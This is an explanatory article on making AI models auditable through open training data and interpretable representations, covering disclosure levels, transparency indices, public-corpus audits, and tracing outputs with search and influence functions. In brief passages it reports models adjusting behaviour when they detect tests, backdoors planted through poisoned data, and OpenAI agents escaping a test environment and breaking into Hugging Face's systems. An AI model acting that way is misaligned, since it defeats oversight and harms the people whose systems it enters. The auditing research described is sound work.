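# Transparency of training data and internal representations as a way to make AI models auditable

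## How training data becomes a model, and what an outsider can inspect

A large language model is a computer program that calculates what text is likely to follow the text it is given. Programmers write the procedure that trains the model, but not the rules the trained model follows. Those rules form as the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to fit an enormous collection of text, called the training data or corpus. Nobody can read the finished weights the way a programmer reads source code, which makes it hard to audit a model, meaning to test it in a structured way against a stated standard. One proposed remedy is to let people outside the developing company see the training data and the internal representations, both of which are usually hidden. Internal representations are the patterns of numbers through which a model encodes its input as it runs.

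### One sentence in training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, invented passages about a government of Mars and added them to a model's training data. In one sentence, the planet undergoes "significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". No model could have been trained on this sentence before, so it is a good one to follow through training.

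A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. "Under" is probably one token and "Zorgon" several. At each position, the model then uses only the earlier tokens to calculate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "political reform under", the first piece of "Zorgon" will get a tiny probability. The training procedure measures the error as the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 13.8 when *p* is one in a million.

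The procedure then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where θ stands for all the weights, *g* for the gradient (the list of those per-weight slopes, averaged over a batch of text) and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give figures for a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published the whole process. The version with 32 billion weights used batches of 8 million tokens and a learning rate that peaked at 0.0006. A sentence of 25 tokens would make up about one part in 300,000 of one such update, and training ran to well over half a million updates. After its update, the procedure discards the sentence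 and goes on to the next batch.

Training on a passage leaves only a faint trace in the model. Chang and colleagues resumed training from saved copies of an earlier Olmo model and measured the probability of phrases like "Zorgon's leadership" at every step. The probability of a phrase jumped just after the model trained on text containing it, then sank as training continued on other text. Repeated exposure built the probability up. Ten identical copies gave a larger boost than ten paraphrases, but that boost faded faster, and the two ended at similar levels. *LMEnt* (2025), a later study of how models gain and lose facts during training, reports that how often a fact occurs does not alone determine whether the model retains it. So an auditor cannot tell whether a model retained a fact just by finding it in the corpus.

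Inferring the corpus from the model is harder still. The final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates, and that sum does not show what the individual updates were. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in transparency because a model's weights do not link back to its training data by default. No part of the file lists what the model learned or which document it learned it from. If such a record exists, it is in the developer's own archives.

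### What the numbers mean while the model runs

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the model computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every token has its own list of activations, called a vector, and each layer of the network updates that list. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with 70 layers and vectors of 6,144 numbers, which comes to about 430,000 numbers per token, not counting the intermediate results inside each layer.

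In a sentence that begins "The men in the park", the next verb should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular, so something in the model's activations has to carry the plurality of "men" forward. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in Pythia-70M, a small model built for this kind of study. They found patterns in the activations that mark a plural noun, and others that push the model toward a plural verb. When they removed these patterns at the noun, the model produced singular verbs, and the opposite intervention produced plural ones. Patterns for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the network marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results. Researchers use the term "feature" for a pattern like these that corresponds to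 a property people can name.

Plurality is rarely stored in a single number on the list, such as the 212th. Solinsky and Pakhomov explain one reason with vectors of three numbers. In their example, (1, 0, 0) stands for "noun", (0, 1, 0) for "singular" and (0, 0, 1) for "animal". The word "deer" in "one deer" is then (1, 1, 1), and each number represents one property. If the network instead uses (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) for the same three properties, "deer" becomes (8, 1.5, 7). The model behaves exactly as before if the next layer's weights change to match, but the 8 no longer represents any single property. Some steps inside real networks favor the first arrangement, but not strongly enough to keep each number tied to one property.

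Crowding may be another reason. A network that encodes more properties than its vectors have numbers must let the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. One number can represent two properties that rarely occur together, with positive values signaling the first and negative values the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this smallest case of superposition. As the properties get rarer, a decoder with one simple nonlinear step recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

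Either cause can make a neuron (one position in the vector) respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an image classifier in which a single neuron reacted to lipstick and to wild boars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that such neurons do not prove superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), neurons with one clear meaning can sit in the same layer as neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But reading a representation generally requires looking for patterns across many numbers. Researchers have built tools for this, including probes and sparse autoencoders.

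### Training stages, and data that training itself produces

Developers train models in stages, and "the training data" means something different in each. Pre-training is a long run of next-token prediction on a huge, mixed corpus. Many developers now follow it with a mid-training stage that uses more specialized material, such as code and mathematics. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list a pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. For the 32-billion-weight model, these steps took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

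Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), most of these examples are synthetic chat data, meaning that another model wrote them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also lists synthetic data, along with material from the internet and public and private datasets. Synthetic data complicates disclosure. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that even if a developer publishes every token it trained on, the data remains partly opaque if a model with secret training data generated some of it.

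In reinforcement learning, most of the training text does not exist when training starts. The developer supplies tasks and a grader. The model makes many attempts at each task, the grader scores them, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each step in Xiaomi's run used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. About thirty such steps would produce as many tokens as Olmo 3's whole mid-training stage used.

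Developers typically throw these attempts away after each update. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept them and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them in order, without the scores and without separating right answers from wrong ones. The copy closely followed the original's learning curve. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model trailed the finished one by 71.9 percentage points, and training on attempts from only the last of 1,000 steps cut the gap to 0.9. The experiment used a small model, and in another setting the last step alone was not enough. But the results suggest that a modest archive of late attempts would preserve much of what reinforcement learning taught a model, and that a developer who publishes only the documents it collected beforehand leaves this information out.

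### What an outsider could inspect

| Object | A question it could answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the corpus contain this book, or these test questions? | Whether the model learned anything from them |
| Code and training recipe | How did the developer filter the data, and what did the graders reward? | Whether the developer really ran this code |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | When did an ability or a bias appear? | Which data caused it |
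| Weights | Does further training bring out a dormant ability? | Where the weights came from |
| Activations | Which properties of this input does the model encode? | Whether the model uses them |
| Outputs | What does the model do with this input? | What it does with inputs that nobody tried |

Auditors group these objects by level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and study outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further, and grey-box access covers everything in between. Training data, code and internal documents belong to a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor with white-box access typically still does not get the training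 data.

Black-box testing shows what the actual system does, but it can miss some behaviors. Casper and colleagues note that it is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use and adjusting their behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as a reason for examining a model's internals.

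More access helps some audits more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their size, what they could see and how many queries they could make. Extra queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than a view of the internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. For detecting lies by language models, a little access to hidden layers brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that were new to the auditor.

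Outsiders seldom get to choose what they can inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that leading developers rarely, if ever, give evaluators training data or model internals. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

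### Open, transparent, auditable

A model is open if anyone may use it, transparent if people can see what it consists of, and auditable if someone can check a claim about it. People often use these three words interchangeably.

If a developer releases a model's weights but keeps its training corpus secret, the model is open but provides no transparency about its data. If the developer instead shows the corpus to an inspector in a locked room, the corpus is transparent to that inspector but not open to anyone. *When Openness Fails* (2025) makes a similar point about releases in general, that a permissive license and a full set of files do not guarantee that people can use them as they hoped.

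A model can be transparent without being auditable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a fully open Swiss model, describes its datasets as auditable because anyone can download them and consult a list of versions and licenses. This lets outsiders check the datasets, but it does not show that the released weights came from them. Repeating the training would not settle the question either, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. Different chips add in different orders, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. An auditor who finds a mismatch can't tell whether rounding or undisclosed data caused it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore reserve "fully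 auditable" for a model whose every training step an outsider can reproduce bit for bit.

### The argument and its premises

The case for transparency about data and representations runs like this: if outsiders can see what went into a model and what it represents inside, they can check what the model is and what it does. Much of the appeal comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code, rebuild the program and confirm that the two match. Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison breaks down. People write code for other people to read, whereas weights have no clear link to behavior, and a few poisoned documents in a corpus too large to inspect can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their objections bear on some of the argument's premises more than others. It has at least six:

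1. The disclosure is complete. It covers every stage of training, including text that other models wrote and the attempts that reinforcement learning generated.
2. The disclosed data produced the disclosed weights, and the model that the public uses runs on those weights.
3. Outsiders can find what matters in a corpus of trillions of tokens.
4. What a model learns follows from its data closely enough that someone who studied the data could anticipate it.
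5. Researchers can read representations accurately, and the model uses what they read. Shi and colleagues treat these as claims of different strength, since a network need not use a feature that researchers can describe well in words.
6. What holds on the inputs that auditors studied also holds on the ones they did not.

Few claims need all six. To confirm that a particular novel is absent from the corpus, an auditor needs a complete corpus that matches the model and a way to search it, but does not need the representations. Confirming that a model will not deceive its users in untested situations requires nearly all six, and this is the kind of claim people most want audited.

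## Degrees of openness about training data

A developer can tell the public a lot about its training data without publishing any of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of disclosure: two kinds of description and three kinds of access to the data itself.

### Five levels of disclosure

A dataset description covers the size of the corpus, the kinds of sources it came from, whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material, and how the developer cleaned it. Readers can use it to compare models broadly, or to avoid a model whose developer admits to using personal data. Most of the developer's choices stay hidden, however. A developer that names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has not revealed which pages it kept or how it processed them. Some descriptions contain even less detail. In July 2026 Thinking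 Machines Lab released the weights of a model called Inkling, and Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, found almost nothing of interest in the document about its training data. Outsiders can hardly check a description against the model, because a model can memorize a text without ever reproducing it.

A supply-chain description covers who collected the data, under what license and with whose consent, which vendors it passed through, and what the people who labeled it earned. It can help a customer who wants to avoid products built on forced labor, or a publisher who wants to know whether a rival got a licensing deal. Shen and colleagues expect that workers, vendors and consumers who know the facts will have to challenge false statements in these descriptions, because the model's behavior would not reveal that they are false. Even the full corpus would not show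 what an annotator earned, so this level of disclosure is useful however much of the data a developer publishes.

With membership access, an outsider can submit a document and learn whether the corpus contains it. A novelist can check for a novel, and a test designer can check for the test's questions. This access doesn't reveal documents that nobody thinks to ask about. The answer depends on what counts as a match. A long, unusual passage gives a fairly clear result, but a stock phrase will appear in thousands of unrelated documents, and a search for an exact copy of a book can miss a slightly different edition. The outsider also has to trust the answer, because checking it requires access to the data.

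With partial access, the developer shares some of the actual data, such as a sample, the public datasets in the mix, or the prompts used to generate synthetic text. NVIDIA, for example, releases a good amount of the data for its Nemotron models but not all of it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). A sample shows what the material looks like at each stage of training. An auditor can also use it to estimate what the rest contains, but only if the sample is random rather than picked by the developer. If an auditor draws *n* documents at random and finds none of a certain kind, then with 95% confidence that kind makes up less than about 3/*n* of the corpus. For 10,000 documents the limit is 0.03%, which in a corpus of five billion could still mean 1.5 million such documents.

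Full access means that outsiders can obtain the entire dataset for at least one stage of training. They can then count, search and filter the data, train their own models on it, and build tools that match a model's outputs to training documents. They can't tell from the files alone whether the developer used all of this data or also used other data. Shen and colleagues consider detecting undisclosed data very hard, because an auditor would have to know what missing data to test for.

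A complete corpus does not show when the model trained on each text. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, therefore also publishes the order of the data and 386 saved training states. An outsider can reconstruct the text used in any training step and compare the states saved before and after it.

How much developers need to disclose about training data depends on what people want to do with it. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide from the European Open Source AI Index, recommends a list of sources for checking rights, the exact mixture for theoretical study, the filtering method for replication, and the full dataset for building new models. The index gives an "open data" rating for any one of these, so a model with that rating may lack the information a particular user wants. The index also rates pre-training data separately from fine-tuning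 data, since many developers publish only their fine-tuning data. If a developer starts from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, full disclosure has to include the earlier datasets.

### What developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their practices and flagship models. The average score was 40.69. Training data was among the weakest areas. Five indicators covered the training corpus's size, languages and subject areas, outside access to it, and instructions for rebuilding it. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight earned none. They averaged 31% on the twelve indicators about how they acquired data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

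The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates the change in companies' behavior because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. Stanford CRFM acknowledges on the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that the team set a higher standard. The response rate is easier to interpret. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

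IBM scored 95, with full marks on every indicator about data, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition push others toward secrecy. IBM may also have had less to lose by disclosing, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Releasing weights did not guarantee openness about data or anything else. Two of the five open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points overall, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

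*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined whether developers that document their data once do so again, which a single year's score cannot show. The study applied 24 pre-training indicators from the index to 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is one release or a group of variants with shared documentation. A description from an earlier release counted only if the later documents stated that it still applied. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked every one against the documents. The second checker worked from the first one's records, so the study has no independent estimate of its error rate.

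The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, with a high of 10, and the 14 open-source entries averaged 16.07, with a low of 14. Much of this gap follows from the category definitions, since Islam and Zaman sorted the models partly by whether data and code were available and then awarded points for some of the same things.

The changes within families are more informative. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive entries, developers lost credit for 38 disclosures and gained it for 28. Total scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries. A developer may sometimes have lost credit only because it failed to state that an old description still held, so a loss does not prove that anyone withdrew a document or decided to hide something.

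Among Meta's open-weight Llama models, the first scored 10 points, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8. Meta's 2023 report on the first Llama named its sources and gave the share of each: 67% from Common Crawl, 15% from a filtered web corpus called C4, and smaller shares from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. It also named Books3, a collection of pirated books. The report on Llama 3.1 gave only broad categories, such as general knowledge at about half and code at 17%. It scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta explained how it had filtered the data and gave details about hardware. Despite that higher score, the Llama 3.1 report told a novelist nothing comparable to the first report's disclosure that Meta had used Books3.

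The three Olmo entries scored 15, 17 and 17. Between the second and the third, the family gained credit for describing its web crawling, its mix of subject areas and its hardware. It no longer got credit for reporting the computation used in the final training run, the provider of its computers and the other models it depended on. These losses matter, but an outsider can fill some gaps in Olmo's documentation by examining the corpus. For example, none of the 14 open-source entries met the requirement for reporting the mix of languages, but anyone can run a language detector on Olmo's data. The scores can also understate Olmo's openness, because Islam and Zaman measured whether documents met the exact wording of each indicator, not what a determined outsider could find out. None of the 41 entries got credit for "external data access", although Olmo's corpus is free to download.

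### Fully open models and how good they are

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the full training data, code, checkpoints and training logs. The pre-training corpus, Dolma 3, draws on web pages, scientific papers and code. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also released Olmo-core 3, a training system for large mixture-of-experts models. Such models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes large models cheaper to train and run. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small, fully open mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights. The model's developers published checkpoints from every major training stage, including reinforcement learning.

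*Apertus 1.5* describes Swiss models trained only on openly available data, excluding material with restrictive licenses. The developers also applied opt-outs retroactively. If a website's owner now tells crawlers to stay away, they remove that site's pages from older crawls too. They released the data, the code, the pairs of better and worse answers used to shape the model's behavior, and a charter of the principles behind those pairs. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the finished models.

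Marin, a project of the nonprofit-funded lab Open Athena, publishes its work during training. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion weights. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) explains that the team publicly documented the data, the design and the loss it expected as the run proceeded. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pre-training finished on November 5. Because the team posts its forecasts before it has the results, it can't quietly revise them afterwards. Outsiders can also see problems as they happen. When the loss of an earlier 32-billion-weight model kept spiking, some onlookers told Marin they thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable.

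Post-training has a more complicated history. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) traces the released version of Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion weights, through 14 post-trained models. The team fine-tuned some, trained others by reinforcement learning, and merged the weights of several. Anyone who wants to know what data shaped the final version has to follow all the branches. The team published a map of them, along with the data and code for each.

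Fully open models are less capable than the best open-weight models, which in turn trail the leading closed ones. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. *Apertus 1.5* likewise concedes that fully open models trail their open-weight peers, although its smaller version followed instructions better than every model in its comparison, open-weight ones included. Size accounts for some of the gap:

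| Model | Type | Total weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (larger version) | Fully open | 32 billion | About 6 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 (larger version) | Fully open | 70 billion | About 17 trillion |
| Marin Snowball | Fully open | 67 billion | 10 trillion |
| Marin 535B-A23B | Fully open | 535 billion | 18 trillion |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 975 billion | 45 trillion |

Marin's newest model comes much closer in size to the big open-weight releases, including the 816-billion-weight model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Data is a harder constraint in post-training. Feuer notes that very little good reinforcement learning data is public, and that other new labs buy closed datasets from brokers, which a project that has promised to publish everything can't easily do. For now, the models outsiders can study most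 fully are not the ones most people use, and a finding about Olmo may not hold for a much stronger model.

### Does "open source" require the data?

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release a system's weights and code, but only information about its training data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must describe all the training data, including data the developer cannot share, and list where others can download or buy the rest. Under Shen and colleagues' levels, this counts as a thorough description, with access only to data available elsewhere.

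The Initiative's main argument is legal. A developer may be allowed to train on data that it is not allowed to republish, and the rules differ from country to country. For example, a model trained on hospital records could be useful to many people, but nobody should post the records online. The Initiative argued that if the definition required developers to release their training data, open-source AI would shrink to a small niche of systems trained entirely on shareable material. Its supporters add that people can adapt a model by training it further without the original corpus.

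Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, reply that this gives up what made the term valuable. Open-source licenses grant the freedom to study and change a program, and in their view nobody can properly study a model whose training data is secret. Further training adds to a model, but it doesn't let anyone remove a bad source and rebuild. The critics also doubt that "substantially equivalent" can be tested, since someone who rebuilds the model from a description and gets different behavior won't know whether the description or the rebuilding caused the difference. Many researchers still use the stricter sense of the term. Lambert, for instance, defines an open-source model as one released with its weights, training data and code.

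Apertus weakens the legal argument somewhat, because it shows that a public project can train a 70-billion-weight model on data that anyone can download, but it does not help the hospital. For auditing, the practical difference between the two standards matters more than the name, because developers can describe only what they know about their data, and they may know little about a corpus of billions of documents. Two large public corpora show how much outsiders can find that a developer's description would have left out.

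### What outsiders found in public corpora

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in 2019 by filtering one month of Common Crawl. They published the filtering code but not the resulting text, and running the code took more computing power than most people had. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, ran the code, put the text online and examined it. As Islam and Zaman summarize, the audit found unexpected sources, benchmark test questions, and filters that disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. The unexpected sources included large numbers of patents, some of them machine-translated, and pages from US military websites.

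Google's filtering code threw out any page that contained a word from a banned list, which was meant to remove obscene and offensive pages. Dodge and colleagues compared the text before and after this step, using a classifier that estimates which dialect a text is written in. The filter had removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. It had also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Google had documented the rule, so readers could know that the filter existed, but they couldn't tell from the description whom it affected. The audit needed both the raw data and the filtering code, because the finished corpus doesn't contain the removed pages.

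LAION-5B, which a German nonprofit released in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web with their captions. Stable Diffusion is the best-known of the image generators trained on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He took entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe and had the images' digital fingerprints compared with those of known abuse images, so that nobody on his team had to view them. This and related searches found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links had gone dead and fingerprints can match only images already reported.

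The suspected entries amounted to about one in 1.8 million. A random sample of 10,000 entries would have had roughly a 0.5% chance of including one, so an auditor with only partial access would almost certainly have missed them. Thiel could find them because the whole list was public. But this also meant that anyone who had downloaded the images had probably downloaded illegal material. LAION took the dataset offline within days and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. By then, several widely used image generators had already been trained on data from the original, and withdrawing the list did not change their weights.

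## Tracing an output back to training documents

The audits of C4 and LAION-5B started from the corpus, but auditors often start from an output that is false, plagiarized or alarming, and want to know which training documents it came from. If the corpus is public, they can look in two ways. Text matching finds documents that contain the same words as the output. Influence attribution estimates which documents, if missing from the training data, would have led the model to respond differently. Influence is closer to what people usually mean by "came from", but estimating it takes far more computation, and the estimates are often poor.

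### Searching trillions of tokens for a phrase

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so a search tool has to sort the corpus in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, did this with a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow. The text "to be or not to be" has six positions:

| Place in the sorted list | Text from that position to the end | Position |
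|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 |
| 3 | not to be | 4 |
| 4 | or not to be | 3 |
| 5 | to be | 5 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 |

The suffix array is the last column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Sorting puts all the places where a phrase occurs next to each other, so the two occurrences of "to be" form a block at the bottom. To find the start of the block, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the text there comes before or after "to be" alphabetically, discards the half that cannot contain the start, and repeats. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The program finds the end in the same way. The length of the block is the number of occurrences, and its entries are their positions.

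Infini-gram sorts token numbers instead of words. Its index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. A single machine built the index for one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. Counting a phrase in that corpus then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. A conventional table of counts for the same corpus would take up 28 terabytes for five-token phrases alone.

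### From an answer to a list of passages

Someone who wants to trace a whole answer doesn't know which phrases to search for. OLMoTrace, a public tool from Ai2, picks them automatically. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. It looks up the entire rest of the answer, which the corpus almost never contains. The longest match must then sit right beside the place where that text would have gone in the sorted list, so one lookup is enough. The program drops runs that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence, or cut a word in half.
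2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten passages for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favors texts sharing many words, especially rare ones, with the prompt and the answer.

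For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 assistant, the tool searches the data from every training stage, totaling 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds. The developers had GPT-4o rate how relevant the results were to the conversation. It rated 63% of the first-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as relevant.

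### Why a match is weak evidence of origin

In one of the developers' examples, Olmo solved a competition problem that involved counting the ways to choose 4 things out of 10. OLMoTrace found the same line of working, ending in 210, in the post-training data. The model may have reproduced the line from that document or another one, or worked it out, and the output would look the same in each case. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as support for it.

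Coincidental matches are common because people reuse phrases. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a 360-billion-token corpus from which they had removed heavily overlapping documents. At the median token, the six tokens before it appeared in sequence somewhere in the corpus. A six-token match in a model's answer is therefore about what one would expect from newly written prose. Longer and more unusual matches are better evidence of copying. OLMoTrace looks for these, but it keeps the most unusual matches from every answer, even when none of them is very unusual.

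Text matching also misses sources that the model has reworded, and it would find almost nothing to match if the source were in another language. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match and left short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/*r* over all queries, where *r* is the true source's rank in the results.

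### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence attribution defines a document's contribution by a thought experiment. Take one document out of the corpus, train the model again from the beginning, and compare the new model's output with the old one's. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from the model that already exists. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the estimate as

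$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

The left side is the change the auditor wants to know. The trained weights are θ̂, and θ̂₋ᵢ stands for the weights that training would have produced without document *i*. The function *f* measures the behavior in question. It is usually the loss on a particular output, which is low when the model considers that output likely. The right side has four parts:

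- *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on document *i*, meaning its slope for each weight.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse converts the loss of the document's pull into a movement of the weights. The movement is large in directions where the other documents hardly constrain the weights, and small where they hold them tightly.
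- *q* is the gradient of *f*, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in the behavior.
- *N* is the number of training documents, since each one contributes 1/*N* of the average loss.

If *f* is the loss on an output, a positive result means that the output would be less likely without the document.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 10, let *f* be θ, so that *q* = 1. The gradient of the loss is θ − *x*, which equals 4 − 10 = −6 for the 10. It rises at the same rate as θ, so *H* = 1. The predicted change is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a new mean of 2.5, compared with the actual mean of 2 for the remaining numbers.

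The formula underestimates the change because it approximates a curve with a straight line. If the 10 counts with weight *w*, the mean is (6 + 10*w*)/(3 + *w*). The slope of this curve is 1.5 at *w* = 1, and the formula uses that slope all the way to *w* = 0. The actual curve gets steeper as *w* falls, because the remaining numbers make up a growing share of the total. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. With *N* numbers, the formula predicts (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change, so with a million numbers it would be off by one part in a million.

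The prediction errors are larger when a group is removed. Adding the scores for the 3 and the 10 predicts that removing both would leave a mean of 2.75, but the mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5. In a real corpus, thousands of documents may state the same fact. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each can have a score near zero even though the model would not have learned the fact without the group.

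The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers stop training before the loss has settled, and the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions, in which case *H* has no suitable inverse. The usual repairs make the calculation possible, but according to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the result then describes a more local change, in which the weights stay near their trained values. They expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex new circuits.

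### Approximations for large models

For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 64 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues avoided building it by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces that layer's part of *H* with a combination of two much smaller tables, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 6,000 inputs and 6,000 outputs has 36 million weights, so its part of *H* would have 1.3 quadrillion entries. The two small tables have 36 million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the combination. EK-FAC also rescales the combination to make the approximation more accurate.

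Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older, iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. They left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out these layers lowered accuracy by about 15% in a small model.

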